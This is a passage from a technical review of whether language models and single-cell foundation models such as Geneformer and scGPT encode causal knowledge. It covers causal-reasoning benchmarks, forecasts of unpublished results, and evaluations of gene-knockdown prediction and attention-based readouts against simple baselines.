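Kıcıman and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 outperformed existing methods on a range of causal tasks. One was the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, where the model can work from the names of the variables instead of the measurements. Someone who knows that mountain tops are cold can say, without any data, that altitude affects temperature.

Zečević and colleagues argue that language models succeed at such tasks by reciting causal facts from their training text, which makes them "causal parrots". They conjecture that a model gives a correct causal answer only when the fact appeared in training and repeating it reduced the training error. They concede that this would be extremely difficult to prove, because it would require tracing the source of each answer. They also doubt that the Tübingen pairs measure understanding. In one pair, the variables are the week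 of measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk.

Whether a model recited a fact may not matter to someone who wants established knowledge, but it matters a great deal for microscope AI, which is meant to reveal things that nobody has written down. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) takes the sceptical side. *DMCD* (2026) offers some evidence against the simplest form of recall. It describes a system in which a language model drafts a causal graph from information about the variables. Its developers' tests suggest that the model used the variables' meanings and did not remember the published graphs. But the model could still have recalled each link separately, for example from a textbook on the equipment.

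A language model doesn't necessarily recall the causal statements it was trained on. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) tested small and mostly older models on causal sentences. The models did no better on sentences from their training data than on newer ones, and the weakest gave the four possible answers almost equal probability.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that passive training can teach a network how to experiment, which is more general than learning facts. They trained a network to imitate an expert working with small systems of five variables. In each system, the expert first set every variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to choose an action that would raise a target variable. Variable D never affected variable E in the training systems. When the network acted in new systems where E depended mainly on D, it earned nearly the best possible reward and matched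 the expert's choices more closely than simple correlation-based rules did.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The task was to discover by experiment whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. The four worked examples in the prompt covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could solve new cases that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

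These results depend on conditions that a passive record often lacks. The network was trained on examples of an expert intervening, and it could run its own experiments when tested. Lampinen and colleagues found that observation alone was not enough during testing. They also caution that their systems were small and that confounding remains a problem for passive learners. A person inspecting an undeployed model could at most learn the experimental strategy from it, and would have to run the experiments themselves.

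### Invented variables

Researchers can rule out recall by asking about things that do not exist. Zečević and colleagues gave models short causal chains with invented names such as "Quab" and "Blaong", then asked whether one thing caused another. GPT-3 answered none of the six questions correctly and GPT-4 answered all six. GPT-4 did slightly worse on chains about real things such as melting poles, answering four of five correctly, apparently because it brought in outside information. Its answers to the invented questions show that GPT-4 could combine causal statements placed in front of it, which is easier than finding a cause that nobody has stated.

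Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested whether models infer causes from text that describes other relations between events. They invented 100 events, identified only by number, and wrote 40,000 short passages about which events came first, which happened in the same place, and what would have happened otherwise. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 models on these passages and asked them which events caused which.

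The 7-billion-parameter version learned mainly word order. When every sentence named the earlier event first, as in "event4 preceded event9", the model identified the cause 93% of the time if the correct answer had the form "event4 causes event9", but only 2% of the time if it had the form "event9 is caused by event4".

Mixing the word order in training removed most of this problem, but the models then tended to conclude that the earlier event had caused the later one, which time order alone does not justify. The larger versions did so more often. The models learned that a later event cannot cause an earlier one, getting this right 77% of the time when guessing would give 50%. But statements such as "if event4 had not happened, event9 would not have happened" did not help them identify causes. After training on these, the smallest model chose the right answer 29% of the time, compared with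 33% for guessing, and the larger ones did no better than chance.

The researchers conclude that language models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond the facts their training text spells out. They tested what a model absorbs into its weights, which is what a readout would draw on. The results do not show how well a model reasons about passages in its prompt, and Llama 2 is far behind current models.

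### Inferring causes from stated correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Corr2Cause, a test that requires only the rules of causal graphs. Each question lists all the correlations and independences among two to six variables, named by letters, and states that there are no hidden variables. The model then has to judge whether a proposed causal relation must hold.

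For example, if A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, C must be a collider, so "A directly causes C" is valid. If A and B correlate but become independent once C is known, the same claim is invalid because it holds in only some of the causal graphs in the Markov equivalence class.

Only about 15% of the claims in the test are valid, so a model that rejected every claim would be right about 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's "valid" answers that are correct with the share of valid claims it finds, on a scale up to 100. Random answers scored 20. GPT-4 scored 29, only slightly above the 26 that a model would get by answering "valid" every time. The best of the 17 models scored 33.

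Further training on more than 200,000 such questions raised the best score to 95. But that score fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the claims without changing their meaning, and to 68 when they renamed the variables using letters from the other end of the alphabet. The model had learned patterns in the wording along with whatever it had learned about causes.

Later models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do much better. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025), OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 without further training, and 84 when the task was split into four prompts. With the four prompts, 91% of the model's "valid" verdicts were correct, and it found 78% of the valid claims. The prompts described the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for working out a causal graph from independences. The result shows that a model can follow this procedure,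 which an ordinary computer program could do without error given the same statements. The model's answers also rely on the procedure's assumption that no hidden variables exist, which would be false in world B.

Tests on the newest models suggest further progress in causal analysis. *CausalDS* (2026) ranks models working as data-science agents. GPT-6 came first in one ranking, with a pass rate of 96%, and fourth in another, with 90%. GPT-5.5's pass rates in the same rankings were 81% and 69%.

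*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that earlier tests, including CLadder, supply everything needed for an answer, so a high score does not show how a model behaves when the evidence is insufficient. CLadder is a set of about 10,000 problems that supply the causal graph and the numbers. The paper proposes measuring "causal caution", meaning whether a model holds back from a causal judgement when a user asks for advice and has only observational data.

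### Forecasting unpublished results

A model cannot have memorised the result of an experiment that nobody had published when its training ended. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used ideas for improving language models that had never appeared online. Expert researchers had implemented each idea. A forecasting system built on language models predicted whether each idea would beat its baseline. It was right for 21 of 33 idea-baseline pairs, or 64%. Coin flips would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill.

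Medical forecasts cover many more cases, but it is unclear what information a model uses to make them. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) draws on 7,207 registered trials and compares forecasts of their outcomes with and without information about the treatment. Hiding the treatment lowered the skill score of a large Claude model from 0.570 to 0.462, so the model kept about four fifths of its skill. It could still use the eligibility criteria and the trial's measure of success to make predictions, much as the pneumonia models could predict deaths without information about the effects of changing care.

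The drop suggests that the model had some knowledge of the treatments. But nearly all the trials had ended early enough that their results might have been in its training data. The researchers could check this only with Llama 3.1 70B, an older model with little measurable skill of this kind. Its results on later trials were consistent with both some real forecasting ability and none.

*Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) tested how well models rank possible drug targets for a disease, before and after the date when each model's training data ended. If the rankings relied on memorized trials, accuracy should have fallen after that date. It changed by only −0.007 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the data were compatible with changes from −0.035 to +0.021. Some trials may have been announced before the date and started after it, which could hide a fall,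 but leaving out the first year gave a similar result. Because the test is based on which trials took place, a good ranking may partly reflect which targets researchers find promising, whether or not the drugs work.

Models can also predict well on new data without any causal knowledge. In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), five language models received 100 examples from each of six datasets released after their training. The variables' names helped them predict the remaining values about as well as the best conventional methods did. A name such as "rainfall" can suggest how bicycle hire will vary, but not what would happen if a city changed its hire prices.

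### The worth of a causal statement

Suppose researchers find a feature inside a language model that represents "X activates Y", and tests confirm their interpretation. The feature shows that the training text supported this claim. The feature's value as evidence about cells depends on how the writers of that text reached the claim.

Imagine that worlds A and B are equally likely, and that a fraction *e* of laboratories force X on and report the result correctly. The others record the correlation and write "X activates Y", which they would do in both worlds because they see the same table. A randomly chosen paper makes the claim with certainty in world A and with probability 1 − *e* in world B. After reading one such paper, the probability of world A is

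P(A | claim) = 1 / (2 − *e*).

If 90% of laboratories run experiments, the claim raises the probability of world A from 50% to 91%. If 10% do, the claim raises it only to 53%. If every paper relies on the correlation alone, the causal wording leaves the probability at 50%.

Reading many papers helps if the model retains their disagreements. In world A, where the effect is real, every paper claims it. In world B, where it is not, 60% of papers claim the effect and 40% contradict them if 40% of laboratories run experiments. A readout that gives only the most common claim would be the same in both worlds. The literature itself would also be the same in both worlds if journals never published the experiments that found no effect.

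*Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that collects causal statements in bulk by questioning a model with 80 billion parameters. Its developers describe the raw statements as fragmented and possibly conflicting, and aim to combine them into a coherent whole. Removing the conflicts could discard the evidence that distinguishes world B from world A.

An explanation, right or wrong, can also determine what a model learns from data that fit more than one conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on scenes in which the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. In the same way, a mistaken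 explanation in a medical article could determine what a model learns from ambiguous records.

A reader can reduce these problems by finding the studies behind a claim and checking whether they tested an intervention. The original text may also be a better source than the weights. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) cites work by Jansen and colleagues in which theories distilled from the literature predicted later results better than a model's parameters alone. A trial report also gives the patients, doses and comparison treatment, which a reader needs to judge where the claim holds.

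## Can models trained on single cells predict what happens when a gene is switched off?

It is hard to trace a language model's causal claims back to evidence, but biologists can test a model's prediction of what switching off a gene will do to a cell by switching it off and measuring the result. Several groups have done this on a large scale and have also compared the models with very simple predictors.

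### Measuring cells and switching genes off

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so the amount of RNA from a gene shows how active the gene is. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these molecules separately in each cell. It produces a table of counts with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Many counts are zero, partly because the method misses many molecules. Analysts usually divide each cell's counts by the cell's total, which varies for technical reasons, and then take logarithms. Public databases hold such measurements for more than 100 million cells, according to Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*. The atlases that developers use for pretraining consist mainly of cells that nobody altered on purpose, so they are observational data.

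Biologists intervene on genes with CRISPR, in which a short guide molecule leads a protein to a chosen gene. The original protein cuts the DNA and can disable the gene entirely (a knockout). One modified version blocks the gene from being copied into RNA, which lowers its activity (a knockdown), and another raises the gene's activity.

Perturb-seq combines CRISPR with single-cell sequencing. Researchers add a mixture of guides to a dish of cells, so chance largely decides which gene is altered in each cell. They then sequence the cells to find which guide each one received and how active its genes were. Cells whose guide targets nothing serve as controls. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers cannot measure the same cell before and after the change. Instead, they subtract the average gene activity of the control cells from that of the cells with a given guide, much as they would in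 a randomised trial. The resulting data are interventional but imperfect, because some guides hardly affect their target and cells that die after a knockdown are missing.

### Deleting a gene from a model's input

Perturb-seq is expensive, and the number of possible combinations of genes and cell types is enormous. In silico perturbation is meant to replace some of these experiments. In Geneformer, a single-cell foundation model introduced by Theodoris and colleagues in 2023, it works as follows:

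1. Rank the genes in a cell by activity, after scaling down the genes that are highly active in nearly every cell.
2. Pass the ranked list through the network and record the cell's embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the cell.
3. Delete a gene from the list to imitate switching it off, or move it to the top to imitate switching it on.
4. Pass the new list through the network and measure how far the embedding has moved, and in which direction. A move from the embeddings of diseased cells towards those of healthy ones might suggest a drug target.

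During pretraining, Geneformer learned to predict hidden genes from the rest of the list. The shift therefore shows how the network's representation of a cell changes when one gene is removed from the input. It doesn't directly give the new activity of the other genes.

Another foundation model, scGPT, sorts the activity of each gene into bins and learns during pretraining to reconstruct hidden values. To predict the effects of perturbations, its developers train it further on Perturb-seq data. The input is a control cell with a marker on the gene to be altered, and the output is the activity of all the genes afterwards. Since no cell is measured both before and after the change, the developers match each altered cell with an unrelated control cell for training.

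If a network were trained only on unaltered cells, deleting X from its input would lower its forecast for Y in worlds A, B and C, although a real knockdown of X would lower Y only in world A. Fine-tuning on a knockdown of X would correct the forecast, because the training data would then include the knockdown's actual effect on Y.

| Training | What the model has learned from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
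| Passive pretraining only | Cells that nobody altered | Geneformer and UCE as released |
| Pretraining plus fine-tuning | The same cells, then measured responses to some perturbations | scGPT and scFoundation after training on Perturb-seq data |
| Training mainly on perturbations | Measured responses, sometimes with a database of gene functions | GEARS, CPA, PerturbNet |

A fine-tuned model can still fail on a gene that nobody has perturbed. Its prediction depends on that gene acting like some of the perturbed genes in its training data, and the model is supposed to learn from pretraining which genes are alike.

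### Predicting the effect of altering two genes

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with simple baselines. Five were single-cell foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, Geneformer, scBERT and UCE). The other two, GEARS and CPA, learn mainly from perturbation data.

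Their first test used an experiment in which biologists switched genes on rather than off. In K562, a line of leukaemia cells, they raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time and of 124 pairs of genes. The researchers trained the models on the results for all 100 single genes and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the results for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this five times with different random halves of the pairs. They measured the error as the distance between the predicted and measured activity of the 1,000 most active genes.

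The first baseline predicted that nothing would change. The second, the additive baseline, assumed that the effects of the two genes simply add up on the logarithmic scale:

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control).

For example, if a gene's activity is 2.0 in control cells, 2.6 after perturbing A and 2.3 after perturbing B, the baseline predicts 2.9 after perturbing both. It uses the data on single perturbations but none of the data on pairs.

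Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the additive baseline. The result was the same with other measures of error and other sets of genes.

The additive baseline can't predict interactions, which are cases where two perturbations together have an effect that their separate effects don't explain. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbation pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. A deep model that had learned how genes work together should have found these cases better than a trivial rule would, but none of the deep models did better than predicting no change.

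Predicting no change can find interactions because many are buffering, meaning that the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If perturbations A and B each raise a gene's activity, a prediction of no change is below the sum and so counts as a buffering interaction. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering interactions. They rarely predicted synergistic ones, where the joint effect exceeds the sum, and were usually wrong when they did. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT didn't vary with the perturbation.

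The researchers made allowances for some of these models. UCE and scBERT have no built-in way to alter a gene, so the researchers added the measured activity of the perturbed genes to the input, accepting that this could leak information about the answer. They also asked the models' developers to check their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the researchers kept the original version.

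### Predicting the effect of a gene nobody has altered

The second test did involve switching genes off, using three knockdown datasets, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1, a retinal cell line. The models had to predict the effects of knocking down genes that were absent from their perturbation training data.

The simplest baseline gave the same answer for every gene, namely the average of all the altered cells in the training data. A slightly less simple one was a linear model:

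activity of gene g after knockdown p ≈ b(g) + G(g) · W · P(p).

The term b(g) is the average activity of gene g over the training knockdowns. G(g) is a list of ten numbers that summarises gene g's activity in the training data, P(p) is a similar list for knockdown p, and W is a ten-by-ten table of weights. For a new knockdown, the model uses the target gene's list in place of P(p). It therefore predicts that knocking down a gene will have much the same effect as knocking down genes with similar activity patterns.

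None of the deep models consistently beat either baseline. The comparison excluded scFoundation because two of the sources lacked most of the genes it needs, and CPA because it was not designed to predict the effects of altering genes that were not altered in its training data. The models' original papers may have reported favourable results because they used easier comparisons. For example, the linear model that scGPT's developers used as a baseline seems to have predicted no change for any gene that was not altered in its training data.

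Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used the linear model to test what pretraining had contributed. They replaced G with the gene embeddings that scGPT or scFoundation had learned from atlases of unaltered cells. The linear model then did better than the average baseline, so the embeddings contained some useful information. But it didn't consistently beat the same model with G taken from the training knockdowns, and pretraining on the atlases gave only a small benefit over random embeddings.

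Replacing P with numbers learned from knockdowns in another cell line worked much better, and was the only approach that consistently beat all the others. The researchers used K562 knockdowns to predict responses in RPE1 cells, and vice versa. This approach had a large advantage because biologists had already knocked down the gene in question in other cells. The predictions were most accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two lines. The improvement came from carrying over the results of real interventions, as in the transportability examples, more than from finding causes in passive records.

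Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), a team at the drug company Pfizer, tested more directly whether pretraining helps scGPT. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, they fine-tuned the model on three Perturb-seq datasets, once from its pretrained weights and once from random ones. To score the predictions, they subtracted the average control cell from both the predicted and the measured activity, then correlated the two sets of changes across genes. The scores of the two versions differed by 0.004, well within chance. Removing the transformer layers, which are supposed to learn how genes relate to each other, changed the score by only about 0.02 and cut the time for each pass through the data to about a twentieth.

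Fine-tuning may have overwritten useful knowledge, but when Wong and colleagues instead kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, the model did slightly worse. The data may also be too small or too noisy to show the advantage. Both studies used data from laboratory cell lines, while Geneformer's developers had excluded cancer cell lines from its training data because of their many mutations. These results don't rule out that atlases contain causal information that better methods could use, but they show that the information isn't yet helping where the models' developers said it would.

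Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026), in *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, tested embeddings from passive pretraining alone. They left the weights of Geneformer, scGPT and UCE unchanged and trained a small network on the embeddings to estimate how strongly each knockdown had altered the cells. Before seeing the test data, they fixed the rule for success, which included beating a baseline that used the measured changes in gene activity directly. The table gives the share of the variation that each method explained:

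| Input | RPE1 cells | K562 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Measured changes in activity | 83.1% | 76.5% |
| Geneformer embeddings | 83.6% | 79.4% |
| Random numbers | 65.9% | 54.2% |

Geneformer fell short of the rule in both datasets, while scGPT and UCE did worse than the baseline. The embeddings did far better than random numbers, so they clearly contain information about cells. But the networks received cells that biologists had already altered, so the test measures how well an embedding describes a response that has already happened. A model could pass it without being able to predict the response.

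### The response that altered cells share

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) compared methods on ten datasets. On the usual scores, predicting the same average profile of altered cells for every gene matched or beat deep models trained on millions of cells. They attribute this to a response that most altered cells share.

This shared response has several sources. Biologists often choose genes from one process, so the knockdowns have similar effects. One widely used dataset targets genes that help manage proteins inside the cell, and another targets genes involved in cell division and growth. The response can also be a general reaction to damage. In the RPE1 data, 46% of the altered cells were in the resting phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of the controls. Many knockdowns disturb the chromosomes, and RPE1 cells tend to stop dividing when that happens. The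 effect was much smaller in K562 cells, which lack p53, a protein that helps trigger the stop.

An invented example shows how a shared response can produce a high score. Suppose that researchers measure four genes and average their changes over many knockdowns. They then test a model on two new knockdowns, D and E:

| Change from control cells | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
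| Average over all knockdowns | +4 | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Knockdown D | +5 | +1 | −3 | −3 |
| Knockdown E | +3 | +3 | −1 | −5 |

A model that predicts the average for every knockdown has a correlation of 0.95 with the true result for each of D and E, even though it gives the same answer for both and contains no information about either gene. A model that predicted E's result for D and D's for E would still have a correlation of 0.82 with the truth.

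Subtracting the average altered cell instead of the average control cell reveals the problem. The specific effect of D is then +1, −1, −1, +1, and that of E is −1, +1, +1, −1. The model that predicts the average now predicts zero for all four genes, so its correlation with the true effects is undefined. The model that mixes up D and E has a correlation of −1.

Viñas Torné and colleagues measured how closely the changes from each perturbation matched the direction of the average change, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. The average was 0.76 in the dataset on protein management, 0.50 in the one on cell division and growth, and 0.32 in the large K562 screen. Across the ten datasets, this measure correlated with the scores of GEARS (0.95) and fine-tuned scGPT (0.91), so the models scored best where the altered cells had the most in common. The scores fell significantly when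 the researchers removed altered cells from the RPE1 data until the mix of cell-division phases roughly matched that of the controls.

They then scored the methods against the average altered cell, as in the example. All the methods scored low on untested single genes, with scGPT only marginally ahead of the others. Another test measured whether a forecast was closer to the true result of its own perturbation than to the results of other perturbations. On average, the models barely beat the baseline that always predicted the average.

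Fine-tuned scGPT showed some signs of gene-specific knowledge. It did better than the average baseline on genes for core processes, such as those for the ribosome, which makes proteins. It also partly predicted which untested knockdowns would disturb the chromosomes, scoring 0.73 where guessing would give 0.5. Viñas Torné and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have given it useful knowledge about groups of related genes. Wong and colleagues' comparison with random weights casts doubt on this, though it used different scores, which a shared response can inflate. Testing scGPT with pretrained and with random weights on gene-specific scores would help to settle the question.

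The shared response is often a real effect of the knockdowns, so a model that predicts it has learned something causal, namely what tends to happen when biologists alter a gene from that panel in that kind of cell. This helps with planning an experiment, but not with deciding which gene to target.

### Which measure of success?

Supporters of deep learning reply that the usual scores are a poor test and hide real progress. In the example above, a forecast with no gene-specific information scores 0.95, so a better model could add at most 0.05. Miller and colleagues argue in *Deep learning perturbation models can outperform baselines on calibrated metrics* (2026) that deep models can do better than the baselines when the measure is suitable. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 review that foundation models do better on some measures in newer benchmarks, and they consider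 the matter unsettled.

Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, help to explain the disagreement. They tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 measures, and proposed thinking of a cell's measured activity as a sum:

activity = unaltered cell + shared response + specific effect + interaction + effect peculiar to the cell type + noise.

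Different measures test different parts of a prediction. If analysts correlate predicted and measured activity without first subtracting the control cell's activity, the score depends mostly on the control cell, because genes differ far more from one another than any one gene changes after a knockdown. Most methods scored above 0.95 on most datasets by this measure. Scores were highest for weak perturbations, where copying the control cell is nearly right. Correlations between predicted and measured changes were instead higher for strong perturbations. Identifying which genes changed is harder still, because a statistical test can detect them only if the model gets both the average change and the variation between cells about right.

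Fine-tuned foundation models predicted the variation between cells poorly. Their predictions for different cells were too alike and drifted towards the average of the whole dataset, and scGPT's match to the real spread of cells worsened as fine-tuning continued. Li and colleagues suggest this happens because the training objective doesn't reward a realistic spread. PerturbNet, which generates a varied population of cells, was best at finding the genes that changed after an untested single perturbation. Its average overlap with the true list was 0.56, while most other methods failed to recover these genes reliably in several datasets. PerturbNet also led on this measure for pairs of genes, although additive and linear baselines often gave better correlations when the training data included alterations of one or both genes.

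PerturbNet's result supports the claim that deep models can outperform simple ones on a measure that matters to biologists. Because PerturbNet learned from perturbations, its result doesn't support reading causes from passive data. Li and colleagues caution that it doesn't show that one design is best.

A method can also score well by using trivial knowledge. Wong and colleagues changed the average baseline only for the targeted gene, setting its activity to zero for a knockdown and to twice its average where biologists had raised it. They then used a measure that counts how many of the other forecasts lie closer to the true result than the right one does. On this measure, the baseline beat every deep model on all three datasets, and it beat scGPT by a factor of between 3.9 and 155, although it contains no information about how one gene affects another. A good score on such a measure should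 not be read as a sign of biological knowledge until someone has checked that it holds up with the targeted gene left out.

Developers can also raise one score at the expense of another. In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model called PRNet on drug responses. The first had to match the activity of individual cells, and the second had to match the spread of activity across cells. The second version correctly predicted the direction of change for 88% of changed genes, compared with 79% for the first. But the overlap between the 50 genes it listed as most changed and the true 50 was only 4%, compared with 14% for the first. A company looking for a marker of a drug's effect would prefer the first version, while one checking whether a drug reverses a known change might prefer the second.

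### Predicting responses in new kinds of cell

Drug developers mostly care about cells in patients, which are harder to alter than laboratory lines, so they need predictions for cell types or donors on which the experiment has not been done. VCBench covers six predictors and three baselines that learn mainly from perturbation data. Mao and colleagues withheld whole cell lines from training, sometimes chosen at random and sometimes because they looked unlike the rest.

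The results again depended on the measure. When the withheld cancer lines were unlike the training lines, the overlap between the predicted and true lists of the 50 most changed genes was 21% lower than when the withheld lines were chosen at random, but the correlation of changes was only 3% lower. In a test on immune cells from new donors, every method had a correlation above 0.9, while the overlap was only about 0.35. A researcher who looked only at the correlation would think the problem was nearly solved. No method was best at every kind of task, and a simple additive model had the best average rank for new donors.

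More perturbation data doesn't always improve predictions. To predict responses in one K562 dataset, Mao and colleagues added data from other studies of the same cell line. One additional dataset improved all six measures on average, but another from the same laboratory made all six worse. Aligning the studies by their control cells raised the share of changes predicted in the correct direction from 57% to between 61% and 63%. Using more cells from the same studies clearly helped with one alignment method, but hardly helped with another or without alignment.

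An atlas of unaltered cells can show how alike two cell types are, but it doesn't show whether they react to a knockdown in the same way. Cells may look alike but respond differently, or the reverse. In transportability terms, the inputs may match while the mechanism differs. Li and colleagues tested six methods for transferring known responses between cell types, and none was consistently good. Transfer worked well across species for an immune reaction to bacterial molecules, presumably because evolution has preserved that reaction. It worked poorly in one set of drug treatments even though the cell types were similar.

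The State model, which Adduri and colleagues published in *Cell* in 2026, is designed to predict responses across contexts. It combines a pretrained transformer with training to reconstruct cell profiles, and takes the experimental batch as an input. Neither of the two independent comparisons, VCBench and the one by Li and colleagues, tests State, although VCBench uses the scoring software released with it.

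The Arc Institute, the Californian research organisation that developed State, also runs the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public competition in perturbation prediction. Li and colleagues used the competition's training data, which cover 150 knockdowns. In the 2026 round, entrants had to predict responses to knockdowns in cell lines that were not in their models' training data. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, says it won with a large atlas of perturbations. That would fit the finding that data from interventions help more than atlases of unaltered cells. But this is the company's own account, and the win doesn't show how much of the result came from the data rather than the model. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the perturbation atlas and scoring both versions on the same new cell lines.

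## Do the internals of single-cell models hold gene regulation or only co-expression?

A model that predicts knockdowns badly might still encode which genes regulate which, and researchers might be able to read this from its internals. The scGPT and Geneformer papers both present this as an important use of the models. Researchers usually look at attention. If a model attends strongly to gene X when it processes gene Y, they take this as a sign that X regulates Y. They can also look at sparse-autoencoder features, since a feature might represent a regulator and the genes it controls. But either method might pick up only co-expression, which would make it a poor guide to which gene to switch off.

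### What pretraining rewards

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the activity of hidden genes, so any gene that improves the prediction is useful, whether it regulates the hidden gene, responds to it, or shares a regulator with it.

A gene's regulator may even be less useful for predicting its expression than other genes under the same control. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and raise or lower the activity of particular genes. Suppose a factor is active in half of all cells and controls two genes, S and T, each of which independently matches its state in 90% of cells. Sequencing counts RNA, not protein, so suppose also that the factor's measured RNA matches its state in only 70% of cells. Predicting T from the factor's RNA would then be right in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of cells, while predicting it from S would be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. A network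 would therefore predict T better from S, although knocking down S would leave T unchanged.

Atlases also cover many genes and tissues, so they could contain some of the causal clues described earlier, such as independences and changes in conditions. But the training objective doesn't reward a network for separating those clues from the rest of the data.

### Attention and the response to knockdowns

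Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen ran the most extensive test of attention in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026), using knockdowns from a very large Perturb-seq screen. For each knocked-down gene, he ranked about 2,000 other genes by the strength of the attention between them and that gene. He then checked whether the genes whose activity changed after the knockdown ranked near the top.

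He scored the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen gene that responded ranks above a randomly chosen gene that did not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two genes respond, with attention scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three don't, with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The responding gene ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Kendiukhov compared attention with the ordinary correlation between two genes, and with three properties of the responding gene alone: its average activity, its variance across cells, and the share of cells in which its count was zero.

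| Ranking method | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in Geneformer | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation with the knocked-down gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| The gene's variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| All three gene properties and attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

In K562 cells, attention was no better than correlations calculated from a single dataset at predicting which genes change after a knockdown. The variance of each gene's expression was a much better predictor than both, although it ranks the genes in the same order whichever gene is knocked down and so contains no information about regulation. It scores well because highly variable genes are the easiest to detect as changed, and perhaps because cells respond in similar ways to different knockdowns.

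Using attention together with the gene properties, instead of the gene properties alone, lowered the K562 score by 0.0004. The comparison covered 559,720 gene pairs, enough to detect a gain of 0.005. Kendiukhov also tried a more flexible model and harder tests on unseen genes, and attention still added almost nothing.

The best evidence for attention comes from RPE1 cells, where it beat correlation by 0.09 across 1,251 knockdowns. But attention again added nothing beyond the gene properties. When Kendiukhov compared each responding gene only with others that had similar average activity, variance and zero counts, attention scored 0.568 and correlation 0.561. He concludes that attention in RPE1 cells is a better proxy for these properties than correlation is. The advantage also reversed in a K562 dataset where biologists switched genes on, with attention scoring 0.55 and correlation 0.65.

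This test can miss real regulation. If a cell compensates for the loss of a regulator, the regulator's direct targets may hardly change, and the test would not count it as a success when attention identifies them.

### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Geneformer has 324 attention heads, 18 in each of its 18 layers, and each head computes its own set of weights. Kendiukhov ranked the heads by how well they matched TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their known targets. Disabling the top 50 lowered the K562 score from 0.704 to 0.701, a drop that could be due to chance. Disabling 20 heads at random lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. He takes this as evidence that no small group of heads holds the information needed to predict knockdowns.

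The position of the heads may explain part of this result. The starting score of 0.704 comes from layer 13's attention. If Kendiukhov also used layer 13 for the scores taken after disabling heads, disabling a head in a later layer could not have changed them. The heads that match TRRUST best are mostly in late layers, while a random selection would include early ones. Using layer 13 would also explain why disabling every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same.

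He ran a similar test on scGPT, measuring how well its attention recovered the links in TRRUST. Disabling the 20 heads that best matched the database lowered the score by 0.04 to 0.10, depending on the tissue, and disabling 20 random heads lowered it by 0.06 to 0.08. The supposedly regulatory heads therefore mattered in scGPT, but no more consistently than the others.

### Recovering known links

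Attention identifies a transcription factor's known targets somewhat better than it identifies the genes that respond to a knockdown. For nine factors with enough targets to test, the average AUROC was 0.654 in Geneformer's layer 13 and 0.672 in layer 17, and every factor scored above chance in both layers. In RPE1 cells, the average for 54 factors was only 0.559.

In his February preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026), Kendiukhov argued that attention does not encode the causal signal researchers usually take it to show. In the version published in *BMC Genomics* in July, he limits this negative claim to predicting responses to knockdowns and accepts that attention contains some information about direct targets.

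How much regulatory information a model appears to hold depends on the control. Some genes have far more recorded links than others, partly because biologists have studied them more, so a method can score well by always ranking those genes highly. Rewired networks control for this. An analyst swaps the ends of two links, so that A → B and C → D become A → D and C → B. After many swaps, the connections are random, but every gene has as many incoming and outgoing links as before. A method that has found real connections should score higher on the original network than on the rewired ones.

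In the preprint, correlations between genes in brain cells scored 0.76 against TRRUST and 0.69 against rewired versions of it, so most of the apparent success came from the number of links. Attention in K562 cells scored 0.63 against rewired networks, so raw scores in the mid-0.6s are weak evidence about particular links.

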